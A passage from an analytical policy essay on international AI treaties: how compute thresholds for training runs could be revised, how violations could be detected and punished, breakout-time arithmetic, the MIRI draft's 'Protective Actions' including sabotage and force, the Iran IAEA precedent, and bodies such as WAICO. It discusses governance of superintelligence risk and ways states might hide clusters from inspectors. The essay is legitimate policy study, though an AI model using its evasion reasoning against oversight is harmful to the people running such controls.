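Tests are also better evidence for tightening a limit than for relaxing one. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, call AI model testing an immature science and quote the British government's AI institute as saying that tests can't yet certify a system as safe.

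Under Article XIV, the council makes bigger changes, such as a new purpose or a different council, by consensus. It must send all parties the proposed amendment with an explanation, but there is no ratification and no minimum waiting period. The review conference, held every three years, is open to all parties but has no power to change anything. Between two conferences, the ceiling could weaken 27-fold or 216-fold. Scher and colleagues chose the three-year interval because AI changes faster than nuclear or biological weapons, but they acknowledge it may still be too long.

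### How an emergency change could lapse

In a hypothetical case, a researcher publishes a training method that cuts the computation needed sevenfold, about as much as the transformer did. The same day, the Director-General lowers the approval threshold for training runs from 10^22 FLOP to 1.4 × 10^21, and the cluster limit from 16 H100s to two. Hundreds of American start-ups and university laboratories that own clusters of between two and 16 chips complain to their government. The United States declines to approve the change, and after 30 days the old limits return. Anyone can now use the new method on 16 undeclared chips, and a run just below 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, can achieve what used to take nearly 7 × 10^22.

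Larger runs are better protected, because China's inspectors could still refuse to approve the new method after the emergency change had lapsed. The harm from the American veto comes from the small runs that inspectors don't see.

The lower cluster limit might achieve little even while it lasted. The draft's 14-day notice period for moving chips would take almost half of the 30 days, and an owner who expected the new limit to lapse would have good reason to wait.

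The text also leaves open whether a council member can use its general veto over the technical body's decisions during the 30 days. If it can, an emergency change might last only hours. Nor is it clear whether the Director-General can reissue the same change on day 31. If she can, she could keep it in force for years against the wishes of a great power.

One way to fix this is to let an emergency tightening continue unless both powers agree to lift it. But a Director-General with one power's support could then impose a restriction that mainly hurt the other. For example, China might refuse to lift a rule that shut down American start-ups. Having the change expire after, say, six months would limit the damage, as would letting a majority of all parties lift it sooner.

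### The 2023 proposal for a compute cap

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, proposes the same initial ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and would have governments regulate everything above 10^21. Miotti acknowledges in the treaty text that dangerous systems will need less computation over time. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. They would also negotiate to create an international agency, which would adjust both thresholds and could lift the ceiling if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

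Annual meetings would be a big improvement on a conference every three years, but these clauses have no voting rule. Before the agency existed, the conference could review the ceiling, but a government that preferred the old ceiling could argue that any change was an amendment that bound only those who accepted it. The MIRI draft gives two states a veto over new limits, whereas this proposal might let any state ignore them. Once the agency existed, governments might have too little control, because the text doesn't reserve any role for them in approving the agency's changes.

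Even a yearly review may be too slow. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. In two months a threshold weakens by about 20% if g is 3 and 35% if g is 6, which is tolerable. But nearly two hundred governments can't hold a conference every two months, so someone else would have to make the routine changes. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold to keep up with better algorithms, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months.

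The parties could also write the decline into the treaty, for example by dividing the ceiling by three every year unless they voted to stop. They would then consent to each reduction in advance, and a deadlock would no longer stop the ceiling from falling. But if g turned out to be 1.6, the treaty would soon be much stricter than the parties intended. And if the cluster limit fell at the same rate, it would drop below the capacity of a single H100 after about two and a half years. No procedure for revising a threshold can avoid this problem, so much depends on whether the research ban works.

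### What dissenters could do

Under the MIRI draft, parties outside the council can be bound by a new obligation they never voted for. Legally, they consented by joining a treaty that allowed this, but their legislatures and courts may not accept that. In 2006 an American appeals court ruled on a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. It held that the decision was a political commitment that American courts couldn't enforce, partly because treating it as law would let an international body legislate for the United States.

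A legislature can approve changes to a treaty's rules in advance. In the American Clean Air Act, for example, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out schedule whenever the Montreal Protocol's schedule becomes faster. An AI treaty could require every party to pass a similar law on thresholds.

Letting objecting countries opt out, as shipping does, wouldn't work for a tighter AI limit. A ship from a country that rejects a safety rule still has to call at other countries' ports, where inspectors can detain it. But a model trained in a country that kept the old limit could do damage elsewhere from there, and companies that disliked the new limit could move to that country.

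Article XV of the MIRI draft lets a party withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and lets a departing state keep its chemical plants. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to hand over or disable all its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment before it leaves. It would also still allow sabotage of, or attacks on, any superintelligence project that state runs.

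Suppose South Korea objects to an amendment that restricts research on memory chips. It could withdraw, but it would have to give up some of the world's most valuable factories, and the amendment would still bind it during the year of notice. Scher and colleagues deliberately made withdrawal this hard because one departure could restart the race, and they say they found no real precedent for such strict terms. The strictness makes sense given their premises, but it means the right to withdraw is no substitute for a vote.

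A vote needn't delay a change, because the Director-General's emergency power already covers the first 30 days. That is long enough for the other parties to vote by electronic message on whether to make the change permanent. The Montreal formula could be adapted so that permanently tightening a rule required a majority of the states with large AI industries and a majority of the rest.

### The danger of easy loosening

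Besides tightening too slowly, limits could loosen too fast. Scher and colleagues argue that their draft can withstand short-term pressure to relax the thresholds because the United States and China would both have to agree. But these two countries have the largest AI industries and would gain most from a higher ceiling. If both governments decided to raise it to 10^26 FLOP, the other parties couldn't stop them.

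Exemptions are an even easier way to loosen the rules. The Director-General can exempt any activity she considers safe from the ceiling, and the exemption stands unless a council member vetoes it. An exemption can therefore last without the two powers ever approving it, while an emergency tightening needs their approval after 30 days. A treaty meant to prevent a single irreversible mistake should make loosening harder than tightening. The drafters surely meant the emergency power for tightening, but the treaty doesn't restrict it to that.

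States have relaxed arms limits together when they feared an outsider. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to keep new battleships under 35,000 tons, but Japan refused to join. By 1938 the three suspected that Japan was building bigger ships, and they used an escape clause in the treaty to raise the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan's new battleships did in fact far exceed both limits. An AI treaty with a similar clause could collapse because of a rumour about one country that had never signed.

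Miotti's text expressly allows a state that opposes a higher ceiling to keep a lower one at home, but that would not protect it from a system built elsewhere. Smaller states therefore have a stronger claim to vote on loosening the rules than on almost anything else. A treaty could require both leading powers and two-thirds of all parties to agree to any loosening, after the technical body had published its test results.

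Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near or would be so dangerous might instead prefer limits that expire every few years unless the parties renew them, so that a nervous minority couldn't hold back useful systems indefinitely. The choice depends on which error is harder to correct. Governments can raise a limit that has stayed too low, though that won't help people who died waiting for a medicine that better AI would have found. If they raise it too early, they can lower it again, but by then someone may have trained a model above the old limit and copied its weights.

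## Responding to violations

Responding to a violation means finding that a party broke a rule, choosing what to do about it, and carrying out that choice. An international institution can make the finding itself if its inspectors have the evidence and its council has the votes. It can choose the response if the treaty gives it that power. But it can rarely carry out more than the mildest measures, because it has no customs officers, banks or soldiers of its own.

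In the dispute over Airbus subsidies, different actors took different steps. WTO tribunals found that European governments had broken the rules. In 2019 a WTO arbitrator allowed the United States to retaliate against about $7.5 billion of trade a year. The American government chose which European goods to tax, and its customs officers collected the money.

### Help or punishment

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally try to keep their treaties. They traced most breaches to ambiguous rules, to governments that lack the means to comply, and to the time it takes to change an economy. Punishment does little about these causes. They recommended clearer rules, more openness, technical help and persuasion, and thought formal sanctions were too burdensome to use often.

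In 1995 Russia warned the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it couldn't stop making chlorofluorocarbons by the 1996 deadline because its economy was in crisis. The parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close the factories that made them. Production ended in December 2000, nearly five years late.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance was high and punishment rare because most treaties ask for little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. Evidence from shallow treaties can't show that deep ones would work without enforcement.

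A ban on training runs above 10^30 FLOP would have perfect compliance today because nobody could carry one out. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would require a much greater change in behavior, since developers had exceeded it dozens of times by 2025.

The history of oil tankers gives some support to both sides. Treaties once limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and captains often ignored the limits because nobody could see what they discharged. From the 1970s, governments required large new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which cost owners much more. Ronald Mitchell found in *Regime Design Matters* (1994) that almost all owners complied. Port inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, as Chayes and Chayes would have recommended. But governments could also detain a ship that lacked them.

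An AI institution would face both accidental and deliberate breaches. A company that adds up linked training runs incorrectly needs a clearer rule, and a poor country that can't find all its chip clusters within 120 days needs help, but neither is the right response to a government that builds a secret data centre. Inspectors may not know at first whether a breach was deliberate, so the institution should be able to stop the activity before it decides who was to blame. The pause would delay a company that made an honest mistake by a few weeks, but it would deny a secret project the time it needed to finish.

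### When the threat of punishment works

A threat deters a government if the expected penalty for cheating exceeds the expected gain:

p × L > s × G.

Here p is the chance that other states punish the violator, L is its loss if they do, s is the chance that the violation succeeds, and G is the gain if it does. All four are the violator's own estimates, so a penalty the violator doesn't expect won't deter it.

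Suppose a government is considering an illegal subsidy that is certain to earn its industry $1 billion, but it expects a 60% chance of retaliation costing $2 billion. The expected penalty is $1.2 billion, so the subsidy isn't worth paying. Other states can punish the government after the subsidy has succeeded, so the probability of punishment, p, can be high even when the probability of success, s, is 1.

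The threat of punishment may not deter a state from building superintelligence. If the first state to build it gained a decisive military advantage, nobody could punish that state afterwards. Other states could punish only a failed attempt, so the probability of punishment, p, could be no higher than 1 − s, where s is the probability that the attempt succeeds. If s were 90%, p would be at most 10%, and the penalty would have to be more than nine times the gain to deter the violator, while no penalty would be enough if success were certain.

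North Korea is a milder example. The UN imposed sanctions after its first nuclear test, in 2006, and heavier ones after later tests, but North Korea kept its weapons, which make attacking it much more dangerous.

Governments' beliefs about AI also affect G. A government that agreed with Scher and colleagues would expect superintelligence to kill its own people too, so it would see no gain from building it and would not need to be deterred. Scher and colleagues want deterrence mainly for governments that wrongly expect to benefit. But a government that fears its rival is cheating may count avoiding defeat as part of its gain.

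Other states can't do much about G, and L has practical limits, so they mainly have to reduce s, which in practice means stopping a violation before it succeeds.

### Acting before the breakout

Paul Nitze, the arms control adviser from the missile-defence dispute, told American senators in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. As a condition on time, this is

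detection + decision + action < breakout time.

A hypothetical case shows how demanding the condition is. Each number below is an assumption.

- **Training:** a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP to train and gives its owner a decisive advantage as soon as it is finished.
- **Hardware:** the violator has 20,000 hidden H100s, which run at 40% of their top speed.
- **Detection:** other states find the site 60 days after training starts.
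- **Decision:** inspecting the site, making a finding and choosing a response take 30 days.
- **Action:** sanctions need 180 days to change the government's mind, while sabotage or an air strike takes 10 days to prepare and carry out.

At that speed the run takes 146 days. The table compares this case with two others.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Action | Total | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
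| Hidden site, sanctions | 60 days | 30 days | 180 days | 270 days | 146 days |
| Hidden site, sabotage or force | 60 days | 30 days | 10 days | 100 days | 146 days |
| The same a year later, if training needs a third of the computation | 60 days | 30 days | 10 days | 100 days | 49 days |
| A state expels inspectors and seizes 100,000 declared H100s, sabotage or force | 1 day | 30 days | 10 days | 41 days | 29 days |

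Sanctions fail in the first case because the training run ends before they work. Force succeeds in the second, but only until algorithms improve. In the last case, everybody knows about the violation within a day, but the response is still too slow. If the parties had agreed in advance what to do when a state expelled inspectors, and could confirm the decision within a week, the total time would fall to 18 days.

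States could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them, since a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. They acknowledge that this may make the breakout time too short, but hope that strong verification and political will can make up for the shorter warning. The table suggests that whether this works depends heavily on how quickly governments can decide.

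Nuclear negotiators faced a similar choice before the 2015 deal with Iran. American officials estimated that the country could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The deal cut Iran's uranium stock and the number of its working centrifuges to extend this to about a year, which would have left time for inspections and diplomacy before anyone considered force.

### Iran since June 2025

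On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran non-compliant because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared locations (IAEA, 2026). The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and it did not refer the case to the Security Council. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) described the resolution as a warning before a possible referral.

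Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States bombed three of them on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. The agency's report of 13 November 2026, which appears in Persian in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes what followed. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

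In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections. But the old UN sanctions returned later that month, after the European complaint under the 2015 deal. In November the Board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

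The loss of access to key sites dates to the first war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear sites. On 9 September the Board finally voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. The last such report, in 2006, led the council to make demands and then impose sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the report, and the council is unlikely to act, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

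In October Grossi told the Security Council that he saw no evidence of repairs at the damaged sites, according to PTI's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But his inspectors can't verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By the agency's measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. The agency has no proof that Iran diverted any of the uranium, but can't rule that out.

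Inspectors have visited the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr but not the bombed sites. At the Board's November meeting, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says it will resume full safeguards once conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency couldn't demand access to the attacked sites unless it first condemned the attacks (JNS, *Iran*).

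The agency investigated, made a finding, negotiated terms for inspections and reported the case. It did not authorise the bombing, which Israel and the United States decided on and carried out themselves. Nor did it authorise the return of sanctions, which three European governments triggered. Each country now decides how seriously to enforce the sanctions, and Russia and China don't accept that they are back in force.

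Supporters of the strikes can point to the damaged plants and the lack of repairs, but the strikes also interrupted the monitoring that could have shown where the uranium was. In Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, blames the attacks for that loss. He is only partly right, because Iran later chose to keep inspectors out and cancelled the agreement that would have let them return.

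An attack on a data centre could leave a similar problem. Bombs would destroy the chips, but a copy of the model's weights might survive on a drive elsewhere, and inspectors would have lost the access they needed to look for it.

### Responses proposed for AI

If the MIRI draft's council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include military force. Other proposals would make access to chips and markets depend on compliance.

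| Response | Who chooses it | Who carries it out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | The institution's council | Its inspectors | The violator has to admit them |
| Surrender of AI chips | The council | The violator, under inspection | A hostile government can refuse |
| Loss of new chips or market access | Exporting and importing states, perhaps on the institution's advice | Customs officers and companies | The violator keeps the chips it already has |
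| Sanctions | Individual states or the Security Council | States and banks | They usually work slowly |
| Referral to the Security Council | The council or a party | The Security Council, then states | A permanent member can veto action |
| Protective Actions | Any party, with or without a recommendation | Its own cyber or armed forces | They may be illegal and start a war |

Extra monitoring suits mistakes and minor breaches. The institution could add sensors, inspect a company's code more often or keep staff at a site. Scholefield and colleagues propose giving similar power to a network of national AI safety institutes, which could pause a model's development if audits showed unacceptable risk. An institute could enforce a pause against a company through its country's law, but would have much more trouble enforcing one against its own government.

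Control over access to chips gives the institution's members more leverage, because few companies make advanced chips. Under the treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, parties normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse sales to everybody else. Sales of chip-making equipment need a separate assessment even between parties, which includes the risk that the buyer might withdraw from the treaty. A government that wants modern AI therefore has a reason to join and comply. But a ban on new chips wouldn't stop a training run that was already under way. Chips whose permission to operate expires, like those in the hardware scheme described earlier, could stop working within weeks if the institution didn't renew it, provided the owner couldn't disable the device that enforces this.

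In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and others propose that an international organisation certify whole countries. Members would ban imports of goods that used AI from uncertified countries and could stop exporting AI chips to them. The organisation would only have to decide whether a country qualified for certification, and customs officers would enforce the trade restrictions.

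The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, already works in a similar way. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks become more cautious about dealing with those countries. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that countries put on the "grey list" lost capital inflows averaging 7.6% of their GDP. Most of those countries had small or medium-sized economies, and a market boycott of the United States or China would also hurt the countries that imposed it.

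The record of ordinary economic sanctions is disputed. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) that about a third of the cases they studied were at least partly successful. Robert Pape, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), accepted only 5 of the 40 successes counted in an earlier edition. Even sanctions that succeed can take years. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, and Iran signed an interim deal in November 2013. In that time Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000.

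Someone also has to check whether states enforce the sanctions. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions remained legally binding, but the UN lost its main source of independent reports on who was breaking them.

Unlike the other peaceful measures, referral to the Security Council can lead to decisions that bind every UN member, including states that never joined the AI treaty. But vetoes would make a referral useless against the United States, China or any country with a permanent member on its side.

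### Protective Actions in the MIRI draft

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a party act against any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that the target is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the draft's rules. The party can sabotage computers, seize chips, or destroy hardware and the facilities that support it.

The action must be necessary and proportionate, and force must be a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The party must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It can't use the action as a pretext to take territory or resources, or to change a government.

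The attacker also has to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and when it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the relevant hardware, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a "measured" action or treat it as aggression. The council reviews the action afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on it could block a finding against itself.

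Article XII doesn't require an inspection or a finding by the council before an attack. Because the draft presumes that unauthorised runs above its limits aim at superintelligence, a company that exceeded a limit by accident would meet the first condition for an attack. Only the requirements of necessity and proportionality would protect the company, and the attacker would be the first to judge whether the attack met them.

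A similar clause in the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee had a bad result. It allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to act alone in Cyprus if joint action proved impossible, but only to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey invoked it in July 1974, after officers backed by the Greek government overthrew the Cypriot president. Turkish troops are still in northern Cyprus more than fifty years later. The clause's narrow purpose didn't limit what Turkey did once its army had landed.

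### Force and the UN Charter

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against other states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may require action before an attack. The obvious objection is that training a model isn't an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state can strike first if an attack is imminent, but fewer accept force against a danger that may develop later. In 2004 a UN panel of senior officials and diplomats concluded that a state with good arguments for preventive force should take them to the Security Council. If the council refused, the panel said, the state would have to use means other than force, because letting every state judge for itself would pose too great a risk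 to world order.

Israel made an argument like MIRI's in 1981, after it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, claiming it had acted in self-defence before Iraq could build a bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. In June 2025 the United States defended its own strikes on Iran as collective self-defence. The council adopted no resolution condemning them, but an American veto would have blocked one, so the lack of a resolution is weak evidence of what the law allows.

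A broader view of imminence would help MIRI's case. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that when judging whether an attack is imminent, governments should consider how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and whether they will have another chance to prevent it. He was writing about terrorists and other armed groups. If one training run could produce a system that nobody could stop, the last chance to act might come well before any attack. But this argument depends on a disputed prediction about AI, and a government could use it to justify bombing almost any laboratory it feared.

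A treaty clause permitting force wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's Charter duties prevail over its duties under any other treaty. Parties could argue that they had consented in advance to force on their own territory, though lawyers disagree about whether a government can give such consent irrevocably. A state outside the treaty hasn't given that consent, and the treaty can't impose duties on it without its agreement. The September version, which has almost the same article, acknowledges that its drafters aren't well versed in international law.

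The parties could ask the Security Council to authorise force in advance under strict conditions. In November 1990 the council gave Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait and authorised other states to use force if it didn't. A similar resolution on AI could cover states outside the treaty and require an independent technical finding before any attack. Any of the five permanent members could veto it, and Russia, for example, might refuse to authorise attacks on its own data centres. Because the technology changes every few months, it would also be hard to write conditions precise enough to prevent abuse.

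### Escalation and the drafters' defence

A dangerous training run would most likely take place in a country with nuclear weapons. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, China would have to decide within hours whether the attack was as limited as the United States claimed. China's promise not to treat a measured action as provocative would do little to restrain it if missiles were landing near its cities. Cyber sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it can spread beyond its target or damage systems that the victim considers essential to its defence.

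Governments would also risk attacking compliant sites by mistake. In the earlier illustrative example, a site that failed two independent checks had a 94% chance of being in violation. If governments attacked every such site, about one attack in 17 would hit a compliant one.

The threat of force could also make verification harder. The American and Chinese governments would both receive each party's declaration of its chips, which would give them a list of targets. Eslami says that Iran built nuclear facilities underground to protect them from attack, while Iran's critics accuse it of hiding them. A government that feared an air strike might bury its data centres, and inspectors couldn't easily tell whether it was cheating.

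Scher and colleagues answer that the draft doesn't create this danger. They argue that governments that understood superintelligence would act to stop it whatever a treaty said, and that similar agreements usually leave that threat unspoken. Stating it openly, they say, makes the consequences clearer to a potential violator and lets the treaty limit the attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that even without a treaty, rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

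This argument has some merit, since a published statement and a later review are better than an unexplained attack. But Article XII goes beyond what governments would do anyway, because the other parties would have to accept the attack in advance and not impose sanctions for it. A government that attacked would therefore face fewer consequences.

The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite show that states use force against weapons programmes, but not that it works reliably. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran then installed thousands more. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for obstructing UN weapons inspectors. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and UN weapons inspections did not resume for almost four years.

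The evidence is mixed on whether military strikes stop nuclear weapons programmes. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor pushed Iraq into the secret weapons programme that inspectors later missed. After Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, there was no sign that Syria rebuilt it.

Scher and colleagues' draft could keep force as a last resort and still make it harder to misuse. It could require the technical body to publish its evidence before an attack whenever the breakout time allowed, and have an independent panel review the attack afterwards. The parties' promise not to retaliate would cover only attacks the panel found justified. A government that was sure of its evidence would lose little under these rules, but one using AI as an excuse to attack would risk sanctions from every other party.

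## Which functions existing AI bodies and proposals include

No international body that deals with AI today could carry out the stronger responses in the MIRI draft. Most couldn't find a violation either, because their members haven't accepted any rule they could break. Published proposals go further, but develop some of the five functions much more than others.

### A cooperation organisation in Shanghai

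On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it a year earlier and will host its headquarters. By August it had 37 members, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European office that follows standard-setting in China. Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are not members, so WAICO has little control over the supply of advanced chips.

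China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives WAICO's aims but not its powers. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examines the agreement itself. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO will match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, help them train people, encourage open-source development and support the UN's work. It will also "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

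Only this last task comes close to governing, and coordinating rules is much weaker than enforcing them. Magliveras mentions no inspectors, complaint procedure or penalties. Kazakhstan's AI ministry, which published a draft of the agreement for comment before the signing, said joining would have no negative social, economic or legal consequences, as Elgeldina reported in *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. If joining places no burden on members, the treaty is shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense.

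WAICO's tasks are weak compared with its voting rule, which gives no member a veto, not even China. The Council must first seek consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. At least two-thirds of all members must attend, so with 37 members, 25 would make a quorum, and 17 of those 25 votes would be enough.

Magliveras worries that decisions might need very few votes. He calculates that 13 would be enough if the 29 original signatories were the only members. The correct figure is 14 if a bare quorum of 20 all vote, because 13 is just under two-thirds of 20. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and he warns that a single vote could then carry a decision. That could happen only if two members were present and one abstained. His broader concern is still reasonable, because an organisation with three active members would not be global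 in practice.

WAICO may accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. This is fairly harmless for a body that runs training programmes, but it would be a serious weakness in one that inspected its donors' data centres.

Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. If it did, it would need a way to interpret and update them. European analysts are more concerned about WAICO's influence on other countries' rules. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, Veronika Blablová describes it as a way for Beijing to promote an alternative to an approach based on human rights, but considers China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

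### UN forums and a European convention

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other groups together to discuss policy, and held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras writes that these initiatives can't produce binding regulation and that the UN isn't discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

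The panel could still help another institution revise its rules. For example, a respected annual assessment of how quickly training methods were improving would give governments a common starting point for lowering a compute threshold. But the panel can't make a developer hand over a model or training logs, so it would have to rely on what others chose to publish.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed, according to the Council of Europe. GPPi, a research institute in Berlin, says this openness lets a regional organisation serve as a platform for standards with global reach.

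Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that no state had ratified it.

Once in force, the convention would require each party to report on its own implementation within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each party would also set up its own independent oversight. A Conference of the Parties could make non-binding recommendations on interpreting the convention. It could also help settle disagreements, though the parties could choose any peaceful means of settlement. An amendment would take effect only after every party had accepted it. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) calls this institutional support "relatively light", since the convention has no implementing organisation of its own.

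The convention would also leave out most of what the MIRI draft covers. It excludes national defence and generally doesn't apply to research on systems that nobody can use yet. A secret training run at a military laboratory would fall outside it for both reasons.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026 by agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate channel for communicating about incidents.

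The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Read literally, the name would suggest that the two powers had opened talks on the systems that the MIRI draft would ban.

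The White House gave no starting date for the US-China AI incident channel and didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share, the Greek outlet InfoCom noted. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger might be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need an agreed threshold and technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

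Triolo's point about domestic reporting matters most. In the Australian case, OpenAI took at least four weeks to report a breach it had already documented. A channel between governments would have the same delay if companies could take that long to inform their own governments.

On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff says China's official news agency reported Xi's words more generally, as a call to prevent security risks and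 keep AI under human control.

Two years earlier, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions but has no text, so nobody can say what counts as a "major" action, or whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds has been involved.

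It is unclear whether the formal dialogue also met in November, as planned. Earlier that month, Bessent said he expected it to include exchanges about how to test advanced models before their release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, VOA reported.

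A modest channel can take on more functions over time, though. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up two centres, staffed day and night, to exchange messages that could reduce the risk of nuclear war. The centres later carried many of the notifications that arms control treaties required. If the United States and China ever agreed to declare their AI chips to each other, they could send the lists through a working incident channel.

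### What the proposals would create

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors, describes four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement about opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set safety standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced systems. An AI Safety Project would bring together researchers and the computing power they need.

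Only the governance organisation resembles the institution an AI treaty would need. The paper discusses how this organisation might check compliance and how control over chips could encourage states to take part. But the functions it lists don't include interpreting the standards or settling disputes about them.

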